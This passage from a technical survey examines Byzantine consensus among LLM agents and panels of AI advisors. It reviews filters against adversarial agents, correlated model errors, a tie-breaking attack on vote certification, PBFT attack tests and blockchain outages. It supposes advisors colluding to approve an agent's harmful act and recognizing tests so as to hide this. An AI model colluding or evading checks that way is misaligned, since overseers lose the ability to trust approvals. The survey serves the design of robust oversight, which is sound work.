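Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a classical algorithm could help the agents agree. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and added various numbers of Byzantine agents. Some Byzantine agents proposed high values and others low ones, to drive the honest agents' values apart. A run succeeded if all honest agents held the same value after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not any agent had started with it.

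With 15 honest agents, the condition n > 3f holds for up to seven Byzantine agents, but the group often failed with far fewer. Allowing more time did not help. With six Byzantine agents, none of the ten runs at each limit (10, 20 and 30 rounds) succeeded.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter from an algorithm for approximate agreement that Lynch and others published in 1986. If there may be B Byzantine agents, software removes the B lowest and B highest numbers an agent has received and passes the rest to the model. For example, if B is 1 and the numbers are 2, 20, 21, 23, 24, 26 and 49, the model receives 20, 21, 23, 24 and 26.

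A Byzantine number passes this filter only if it lies within the range of the honest numbers. One lower than all of them would be among the B lowest, so the software would remove it. The original algorithm then uses a fixed formula to compute each participant's next value, but in the experiment the language model chose that value, so the proof did not apply.

The filter nevertheless raised the success rate to about 100% in tests with 30 runs per setting. Anand and Pappas also tried it with B set to 6 when there were fewer than six Byzantine agents. The table gives the results of ten runs per setting, with 95% intervals calculated from those counts.

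| Byzantine agents | Success without filter | Success with filter (B = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% (31–83%) | 100% (72–100%) |
| 2 | 30% (11–60%) | 100% (72–100%) |
| 4 | 20% (6–51%) | 100% (72–100%) |

The first row suggests that protection from Byzantine agents is only part of the filter's benefit. Even with no Byzantine agents, the filter removed 12 numbers and left the model only two or three from the middle of the range. This settled most of the choice in advance, so the agents had little left to disagree about.

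The filter also kept working when there were too many Byzantine agents to satisfy n > 3f. This is consistent with the bound, which concerns the worst possible adversary. These Byzantine agents did not know about the filter, and they proposed extreme numbers, which it removes. Anand and Pappas warn that a cleverer adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

### Why the theorems do not carry over

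The failures of unfiltered agents do not contradict the theorems either. When n > 3f, some algorithm reaches agreement, but participants trying to agree will not necessarily find or follow it. In distributed computing, a participant counts as correct only if it carries out every step of the protocol. A model that miscounts votes or fails to apply a rule is faulty, even if nobody tampered with it. A group of 15 can tolerate four Byzantine faults, but all 15 "honest" Llama agents might be faulty in this sense.

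Small error rates add up quickly. If 16 agents must each take ten steps, and each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that no agent makes a mistake is only about 20%.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured how well models follow through on their own announcements. The test uses Dijkstra's dining philosophers, who sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours and need both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the other, nobody ever eats. Five agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash stalled in 90% of 30 runs (95% interval 74–97%).

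When these agents could exchange three rounds of messages before each move, they stalled in none of 20 runs (0–16%). They made the move they had announced only 76.2% of the time. Some of the other moves may have been sensible responses to later messages, but a protocol whose proof assumes that agents keep their promises could not tolerate them.

A clear rule worked as well as discussion. Hasan and BusiReddyGari added a paragraph to the prompt telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, and again none of the 20 runs stalled. So models can follow a short, explicit protocol, at least for a simple task, even when they fail to invent one.

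Agreement is also harder to maintain because language models can change their answers after a majority has formed. In protocols such as Paxos, a value that a majority has accepted stays accepted. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, so the majority answer changes from 17 to 13. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers after such an exchange, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed one.

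Ruan and colleagues therefore use software that accepts an answer only when enough agents have kept to it for a set number of rounds. Their protocol tolerates agents that stop responding, but not agents that lie. Its proof also assumes that an agent shown its peers' reasoning can match the best answer among them, which nobody can guarantee for a language model.

### Filtering answers by quality

Sorting works for numbers, but most questions for advisors have answers that software cannot put in order. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace the sorting with the models' own judgement. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers a question and sends the answer to its neighbours in the network. It then does the following in each of six rounds:

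1. It scores its own answer and each neighbour's answer from 0 to 1.
2. Among the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It revises its own answer in light of the ones that remain.

F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours an agent may have. The network must also be connected well enough that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Discarding F messages per agent then cannot split the network into isolated parts. Lee and colleagues prove that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee gives little protection if the model scores wrong answers highly.

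They compared their method with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that gives more weight to agents reporting high confidence. The adversarial agents gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after discussion, in groups of seven where every agent could talk to every other. The first three groups had two weaker honest agents and one adversary, and the last had three adversaries.

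| Strong model | Questions | Self-Anchored Consensus | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 mathematics problems | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
| GPT-5 | 30 commonsense questions | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

Trusting agents' self-reported confidence was clearly a mistake, and Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the damage. But the strong agents in all four groups were slightly less accurate after discussion than before. In another test, where Qwen3-4B was the strong model, the strong agents' accuracy rose from 68% to 72%.

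In the last row, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents started with the right answer to every problem, and there were only three adversaries. A program that picked the most common of the seven initial answers would have been right every time, using seven model calls per problem instead of the 91 needed for six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus.

### Leaders and medians

In PBFT and similar protocols, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, argue that this works badly for language models because each dishonest leader wastes a round of slow model calls, and the group may accept a mediocre proposal even when another member has a better one.

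Jo and Park's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Several worker models answer the question at the same time, and evaluator models then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency. Each evaluator's five scores for an answer form a point in five-dimensional space. The system combines the points for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and chooses the answer with the best combined score.

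With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 82 and 85 points and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average falls to 49 but the median only to 80.

Jo and Park tested the system on 100 difficult multiple-choice questions and compared it with two leader-based voting rules.

| Method | Correct answers out of 100 | 95% interval |
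|---|---|---|
| DecentLLMs | 71 | 61–79% |
| Leader's answer needs two thirds of votes | 64 | 54–73% |
| Leader's answer needs a majority | 50 | 40–60% |

This comparison favours DecentLLMs because Jo and Park did not run the leader-based systems. They assumed that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still win enough votes. For speed, they also assumed the worst case, in which one dishonest leader follows another. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds no matter how many agents were dishonest, while the simulated delay of the leader-based systems grew with each dishonest leader.

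A system without a leader still has to wait for its members. In *DecentLLMs*' synchronous design, the time limit must be long enough for the slowest honest model. Ruan and colleagues found that on AIME problems the slowest of three models averaged 371 seconds per round and the fastest averaged 6. Their protocol has a leader but stops waiting as soon as enough agents agree. In experiments reported in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), slow agents delayed centrally coordinated teams more than teams that organized themselves.

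Jo and Park also added dishonest evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The system kept choosing an honest worker's answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the dishonest worker's answer, although most evaluators were still honest. The geometric median stays within some distance of the honest scores as long as most evaluators are honest, but that distance can be large when the majority is narrow. On the scores published for this example, the ordinary median of each answer's total would still have put a correct answer first, with 66 points against 39 for the dishonest one.

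### Asking models to agree or counting their votes

Designers can tell a group of models to discuss a question until they agree, or they can collect separate answers and count them with ordinary code. With counting, a model that misunderstands the procedure can only cast a wrong vote or fail to vote, and an approval threshold can allow for both.

Majority voting also often gives better answers than debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared a majority vote among five independent answers with several forms of debate. Averaged over seven benchmarks, voting scored 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, and the best form of debate scored 73.8%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the scores were 72.4% and 69.9%. They also prove that if agents treat each peer's answer as one more piece of evidence, debate does not change their average confidence in the right answer.

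Whether agents do better by voting or by discussing until they agree depends on the task and the model. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, found that groups of three Llama 3 agents did better on reasoning tasks when they voted, but slightly better on knowledge questions when they had to talk until they agreed. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in legal reasoning tests, voting was better for models with about 8 billion parameters, which tended to adopt the first or dominant view. Discussion until agreement was generally better for models with 30 billion or more.

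Kaesberg and colleagues also found that when each model could approve as many answers as it liked, 59% of the discussions ended without a decision, because agreeable models approved everything and the answers tied. Similarly, an agent that requires approval from five of its seven advisors gets little protection if the advisors approve nearly every request.

Code that counts votes can have flaws too. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a system that certifies a verdict if 2f + 1 agents sign it and can otherwise abort. They then found an attack on it. Suppose five of eight honest agents say the evidence for a claim is insufficient, while three say it supports the claim. Two Byzantine agents join the three, making a 5–5 tie. The published tie-breaking rule favoured "support", so the system certified the honest minority's verdict.

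Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote, which lowered the share of rounds that ended in a verdict by at most two percentage points. The same weakness shows up in the quorum arithmetic for consensus, where a quorum of 2f + 1 = 5 is right for seven agents, but among ten, two opposing verdicts can each reach it. A quorum of seven would have blocked the attack.

Counting independent votes works badly when each advisor knows something the others don't. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave agents a staffing problem in which each held one private fact. After ten rounds of messages, the decision was the median of their proposals. In a harder version, two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and another was that a contract had been cancelled. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, none was adversarial, and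 nobody asked them to agree.

| Task, with explanations shared (240 runs each) | Median accurate | Agents agree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine separate facts | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Also spot duplicates and cancellations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |

When agents sent only their numbers, without explanations, the median was accurate in 3.3% of runs on the easier task and 0.8% on the harder one. Discussion was therefore essential. The agents did not have to agree, however, since in 30% of runs on the harder task the median was accurate although they still disagreed. An agent with seven advisors could likewise let them share facts first and then have code count their separate verdicts.

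### How far the results generalize

The low success rates of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.2-3B are poor estimates for stronger models. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups of 4 to 16 honest agents could choose the same value, 0 or 1, while talking only to their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time and GPT-4.1 mini 99% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 67% for Llama 4 Scout. The task is easier than agreeing on a number from 0 to 50, and a group that always chose 0 would pass, but the best models had solved it by mid-2025.

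Stronger models still stall on harder tasks. In the dining philosophers test without messages or extra rules, GPT-5.2 stalled in 25% of 20 runs (11–47%) and Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% (34–74%), while agents that moved at random stalled in only 13% of 30 runs (5–30%). Even when the philosophers moved one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 stalled in 60% of runs, largely because it waited so often.

Recent models can also differ widely. On the harder staffing task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups were both accurate and in agreement in all 40 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol groups were in only five. Gao requested low reasoning effort from every model, so these figures may understate what the models can do. The 40 runs also cover only eight problems, each repeated five times, so they are weaker evidence than 40 separate problems would be.

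None of these studies combines recent models, exact agreement, and adversaries that can send different messages to different agents, which is the combination that matters most for Byzantine agreement. Lee and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol in a group with adversaries but measured accuracy, and Gao measured agreement without adversaries. The adversaries in the four main experiments also followed fixed instructions or scripts, so a more inventive attacker might do more damage.

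## Failure rates and shared failures: how likely too many faults are

The theorems take f as given, so designers must estimate separately how often a real group will have more than f faulty members. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) argues that no consensus protocol is 100% safe or live, because every machine can fail. It calls for designers to state reliability as a probability, as storage services already do.

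### Independent failures

Frank and colleagues give each machine a fixed probability of failing and assume that machines fail independently. A group of n machines has 2ⁿ possible combinations of working and failed machines. A combination is safe if the working machines agree whatever order messages arrive in, and live if they eventually commit every operation. The group's probability of being safe is the total probability of the safe combinations, and its probability of being live is the total probability of the live ones.

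If four PBFT replicas each fail independently 1% of the time, all four work 96.06% of the time (0.99⁴), and exactly one fails 3.88% of the time (4 × 0.01 × 0.99³). In the remaining 0.06% of cases, more than one fails, which exceeds the one fault that PBFT can tolerate with four replicas (f = 1).

| Replicas | f | Votes required | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
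| 5 | 1 | 4 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 99.99993% | 99.995% |

Adding a fifth replica to a group of four reduces the probability of losing safety about sixtyfold, although f stays at 1 and the usual theory therefore gives no reason to add it. Five replicas require four votes instead of three, so it takes three Byzantine replicas to break safety instead of two. The probability of a stall rises by about two thirds, because any two failures among five replicas cause one, instead of any two among four. Five replicas are also safer than seven, but they stall far more often.

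The safety column is pessimistic for ordinary hardware because it counts every failure as Byzantine. According to Frank and colleagues, about 0.01% of processors at Google silently compute wrong results, while 4% of servers fail each year.

The percentages also have no time unit. If 1% is the chance that a replica fails in a given month, and operators repair everything at the end of each month, a group of four has about a 7% chance of exceeding its limit at least once in ten years.

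Frank and colleagues also analysed Raft, a widely used protocol that tolerates only crashes. The table gives the probability that a group is both safe and live.

| Machines | Each fails 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.97% | 99.88% | 99.53% | 98.18% |
| 5 | 99.9990% | 99.992% | 99.94% | 99.55% |
| 7 | 99.99997% | 99.9995% | 99.992% | 99.88% |
| 9 | 99.999998% | 99.99996% | 99.9988% | 99.97% |

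A group of nine machines that each fail 8% of the time is as reliable as a group of three that each fail 1% of the time. If the less reliable machines cost a tenth as much each, the group of nine costs about a third as much as the group of three. Under the paper's conditions, Raft's safety depends only on the size of its quorums, so both groups fall short of 100% reliability only because they sometimes stall.

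### When all the advisors fail together

The same arithmetic applies to an agent with seven advisors that each fail 1% of the time. If the agent needs all seven approvals, a single silent or wrongly objecting advisor blocks it, which happens 6.8% of the time. If it needs only five, blocking it takes at least three failures at once, which happens about 0.003% of the time.

Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that all the advisors fail together, perhaps because of a bad update to a model they share.

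| Event | Independent failures only | With a 0.5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| More than one of four replicas is faulty | 0.06% | 0.56% |
| Faulty advisors can block an agent that needs seven approvals | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| Faulty advisors can block an agent that needs five approvals | 0.003% | 0.50% |
| Five or more of seven advisors are faulty, so they can approve an act by themselves | 0.0000002% | 0.50% |

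Almost all the risk to an agent that needs five approvals now comes from the shared failure. If that failure makes advisors approve wrongly, requiring all seven approvals or adding more advisors with the same weakness does not help, because they all approve. Halving each advisor's individual failure rate would barely change the 0.50% risk, while cutting the shared failure rate to 0.1% would reduce it almost fivefold.

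Frank and colleagues acknowledge that real faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities, and they call modelling correlated failures an open challenge. Their tables are therefore best read as upper limits on what redundancy can achieve at a given failure rate.

### Programs written separately

N-version programming is meant to make software failures independent. Separate teams write the same program, and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

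Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing the work with one another. Twenty-seven programs passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each program on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

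About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

The experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that voting may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misdescribing it.

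Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. In a million later tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. When checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

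Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing also cannot establish independence when failures are extremely rare. Showing with 95% confidence that five of seven advisors fail together on no more than 0.0000002% of requests would require about 1.5 billion requests with no such failure.

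### Shared errors among language models

Language models learn from overlapping data, which is a reason to expect them to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

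This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare two models' overall agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two advisors each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy.

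In the same study, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An advisor may therefore be too lenient with an agent built on the same model or a similar one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a whole panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effectively independent votes:

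effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of judges, not an approval threshold. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges give 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

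People also disagree on many of the items, so the error rates are higher than they would be for clear questions. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was right 92.7% of the time but still had only about two effective votes.

### Why pairs are not enough

Even accurate figures for how often each pair of advisors fails together do not determine how often all of them do. Suppose each of three advisors fails on 10% of requests, and each pair fails together on 2%. All three might fail on the same 2% of requests, or each pair might fail on a separate 2%, so that all three never fail at once. The pairwise correlations are identical in both cases, but an agent that needs all three approvals is much safer in the second.

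In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that real models were closer to the dangerous case. All 67 models tested got the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems wrong, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, with a 95% interval of 3.0–8.1%, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a mistake shared by every model. If the figure is right, no vote among these models could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy.

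### Can diversity reduce the overlap?

The usual reply is to choose advisors from different developers, trained on different data or using different methods. Several studies have compared more and less diverse groups. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then measured the improvement from majority voting as a share of the improvement expected if the models failed independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, mainly by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity.

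| Measure | Same model or family | Different models or families |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gain achieved by voting among five programs (Nogueira and colleagues) | 24% | 44% |
| Correlation between two judges' errors (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Correlation between two models' errors (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both models accept (Gorbett and colleagues) | 9.8% | 8.9% |

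Using different models clearly helps more than repeating answers from one model. Chen also found this when the models were equally good. Using models from different developers helps less. Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9. Gorbett and colleagues, using another way of reading the models' internal activity, found slightly more shared false approvals across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

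Changing the method while keeping the same models has so far done little to make their errors more independent. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. In Kohli's study, asking the model judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Gorbett and colleagues reduced shared false approvals from 13.3% to 9.1% by reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, but only because this made each verdict more accurate. Kohli estimates that panels of people had four to six effective votes, about twice as many as panels of models. Mixed panels of people and models might do better, but Kohli leaves that question open.

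It is also unclear whether more capable models share more failures. Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that better models make more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Nogueira et al. found that in programming, stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. The studies measure different things, so both findings may be right.

A formula that Gorbett and colleagues use helps to show when correlation matters. If two advisors wrongly approve a bad request with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both approve it is:

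p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues conclude that choosing a more accurate model matters more than choosing one from a different family, because correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors in their data. But their models made many errors, and correlation accounts for a larger share when errors are rare. When two advisors each wrongly approve 1% of bad requests, both approve 0.01% of bad requests if their errors are independent, 0.27% at a correlation of 0.26, and 0.37% at a correlation of 0.36. Correlation accounts for nearly all the risk in the last two cases, so diversity helps more when advisors are already accurate.

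Designers can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. If two models accept both, they must share at least one error. The method misses errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

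### Correlation and collusion

Shared training data or an unusually hard question can produce a high correlation without any communication or common aim, so none of these measurements shows that models cooperate. Knight and Leveson's students were told not to discuss the task and still made the same mistakes.

A low correlation does not rule out collusion either. Advisors could answer every benchmark question honestly and coordinate only to get an agent's harmful act approved. If they did so on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary requests would have about a 90% chance of containing no collusion. If they could recognize tests, even a much larger test might not reveal it.

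Correlation may still show where coordination would be easiest. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity could help AI agents cooperate and also lead to scheming, though they did not test this. Similar advisors may also fall for the same deceptive request, so an attacker could exploit them without their cooperation.

The theorems hold even if faulty participants collude, as long as there are at most f of them. Designers who worry about collusion should therefore make f at least as large as the biggest group of advisors that might coordinate, even if the measured correlation within that group is low. If four of seven advisors run on the same model and might act together, f must be at least four. Since n must be greater than 2f, the agent would then need at least nine advisors, of which no more than four might coordinate.

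## Attack tests and outages of running systems

A system can stay within its limit of f faulty replicas and still run too slowly to be useful. In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) attacked PBFT and several later systems in a laboratory. A single dishonest client or replica could cut their speed by more than 90%, and in some tests to zero. Castro and Liskov had reported favourable measurements of PBFT ten years earlier, but those were taken in normal operation.

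### Dishonest clients and slow leaders

The table shows how many requests per second PBFT, Zyzzyva and Aardvark completed. Zyzzyva is a 2007 protocol that is faster than PBFT, and Aardvark is Clement and colleagues' own design. Each system had enough replicas to tolerate one Byzantine fault.

| Attack | PBFT | Zyzzyva | Aardvark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61,710 | 65,999 | 38,667 |
| A client sends requests that only the leader can verify | 0 | 0 | 38,667 |
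| The leader delays each proposal by 1 millisecond | 5,041 | 27,776 | 38,542 |
| The leader delays each proposal by 100 milliseconds | 1,097 | Crashed | 37,903 |
| A client floods the network | Crashed | Crashed | 7,873 |
| A replica floods the network | 251 | 0 | 11,706 |

The first attack needs no faulty replica, only a dishonest client. PBFT clients authenticate a request with a separate short code for each replica instead of a signature, because the codes are much faster to compute. A dishonest client can attach a valid code for the leader and invalid codes for the other replicas. The leader then proposes a request that the other replicas cannot verify.

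Under PBFT's design, the replicas should then change leaders after a timeout and serve other clients until the dishonest client interferes again. In the tested software, the replicas kept changing leaders and the experiment never finished. Zyzzyva's developers had not fully implemented the procedure for this case. These zeros therefore come from faulty or unfinished code, which a proof about a protocol does not cover.

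A leader can exploit PBFT's design by delaying each proposal for 100 milliseconds. This does not trigger the timers that would make the replicas replace the leader, so it stays in charge while throughput falls to 1.8% of normal. The attack is consistent with the proof of liveness, which guarantees that the replicas eventually execute every request but sets no minimum speed.

A dishonest leader can also slow down a single client. In one test, PBFT's leader proposed a particular client's requests only after receiving each one nine times. That client completed 1.25 requests per second, while the others averaged 1,446. In *Prime*, Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) also criticize earlier protocols, arguing that a system can be formally safe and live yet too slow to be of much use under attack.

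A faulty advisor could slow down an agent in the same way. Suppose seven advisors each have an hour to reply, and one always replies after 59 minutes. An agent that needs all seven approvals and handles one request at a time can process at most 24 requests a day. If it needs only five approvals, it doesn't have to wait for the slow advisor.

Aardvark follows the same basic steps as PBFT, with three main changes:

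- Clients sign their requests, so all correct replicas reach the same conclusion about whether a request is genuine. Each replica checks a cheap code first, which limits how many false signatures an attacker can make it verify.
- Each replica uses a separate network card and a separate queue for every other replica, and another for clients. A flood from one source cannot crowd out everyone else's messages.
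- Replicas demand a minimum speed from the leader. After five seconds in charge, a leader must reach 90% of the best throughput achieved under recent leaders, and the requirement then keeps rising until the leader misses it and the replicas replace it.

Without any attack, Aardvark is 37% slower than PBFT. Most of the difference comes from the signatures, since Aardvark reaches 57,405 requests per second without them. The regular leader changes reduce throughput by less than 3%. Many services would lose little throughput overall, because they spend most of their time executing requests. Clement and colleagues calculate that if each request takes 100 microseconds to execute, a protocol with twice PBFT's overhead lowers total throughput by only 12%.

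Aardvark's designers also prove that, as long as messages arrive on time, its throughput under attack stays within a constant factor of its normal throughput. A guarantee of eventual progress sets no such limit on how slow a system can become. The tests are less conclusive because the designers chose the attacks themselves. They tried to come close to the worst case but acknowledge that nobody can test every possible Byzantine behaviour.

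### Finality and the inactivity leak

The systems in these tests stop making progress when they cannot assemble a quorum. Ethereum's validators instead keep adding blocks however few are online, but they treat a block as final only once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it. A shop can wait for finality or accept a payment as soon as it appears in a block, at the risk that a competing chain later replaces that block.

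Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, each with room for one block, and groups 32 slots into a 6.4-minute epoch. Votes first make a block "justified" and then, usually an epoch later, final. Finality normally lags two epochs behind the newest block (Seri-Levi, *The Pectra Holesky Incident*). By the quorum arithmetic, two conflicting blocks can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake vote for both. Ethereum punishes such double voting by "slashing", which destroys some or all of a validator's stake.

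Ethereum's finality rule prioritises safety over liveness, at least for the first few weeks of an outage. A developer quoted in the Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* writes that Ethereum "prioritises liveness over safety", which is true of new blocks.

If more than four epochs pass without finality, a mechanism called the inactivity leak begins. Validators that don't vote lose stake, slowly at first and then faster. The remaining validators' share of the vote therefore grows until they can finalize blocks on their own. Let a be the share of the stake that is absent at the start, and x the fraction of that stake left after the penalties. Finality returns when:

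(1 − a) / (1 − a + ax) ≥ 2/3

This simplifies to x ≤ (1 − a)/(2a). If 40% of the stake is absent, the absent validators must lose a quarter of their stake, which takes about two weeks at Ethereum's penalty rates. If 50% is absent, they must lose half of their stake, which takes about three weeks.

The leak compromises safety if the absent validators are working but cut off. Suppose a network partition splits the stake in half. Each side continues its own chain, on which the other side's stake leaks away. After about three weeks, the two sides can finalize conflicting histories, even though no validator has voted twice or broken any other rule.

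Partially synchronous protocols stay safe however long a partition lasts, but with Ethereum's inactivity leak, safety in effect depends on no partition lasting longer than about three weeks. That is long enough for people to notice a partition and intervene.

A chain that halts without a quorum stays safe however long a network partition lasts, but if neither side has a quorum, nobody can make a payment until the two sides reconnect.

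An agent that stops counting silent advisors gives up some safety to keep acting, much as Ethereum does. Suppose two of its seven advisors are faulty and it needs five approvals to act, so at least three must come from honest advisors. If an outage silences three honest advisors and the agent then accepts three approvals from the remaining four, the two faulty advisors need only one honest approval to get an act through.

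### Six outages

The table summarizes six cases, mostly from the developers' own reports. In each case, the cause was a fault in software that many validators shared.

| Network and date | Duration | Share of stake affected | What stopped | How it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 11 and 12 May 2023 | 25 minutes, then about an hour | Up to 60%, then 69%, not voting | Finality | Without intervention |
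| Solana, 6 February 2024 | 5 hours | Over 95% running the faulty version | Everything | Patch and coordinated restart |
| Holesky test network, February–March 2025 | 2 weeks | Over two thirds accepted an invalid block | Finality | Operators switched chains by hand |
| Ethereum, 4 December 2025 | 4.5 hours | Up to 25% not voting | Some blocks | Operators changed a setting |
| Sui, 14 January 2026 | 6.5 hours | Over a third in disagreement | New transactions | Software fix |
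| Sui, 28–29 May 2026 | Three halts, the first of nearly 6 hours | Not published | New transactions | Two successive fixes |

Ethereum's validators can choose among several independently written programs. In May 2023, two of these, Prysm and Teku, became overloaded while checking valid votes that referred to old blocks. According to Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developers, Prysm recomputed earlier states of the chain to check such votes, sometimes doing the same work repeatedly. *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality* (Thiery, 2023) traces the disruption to the same cause.

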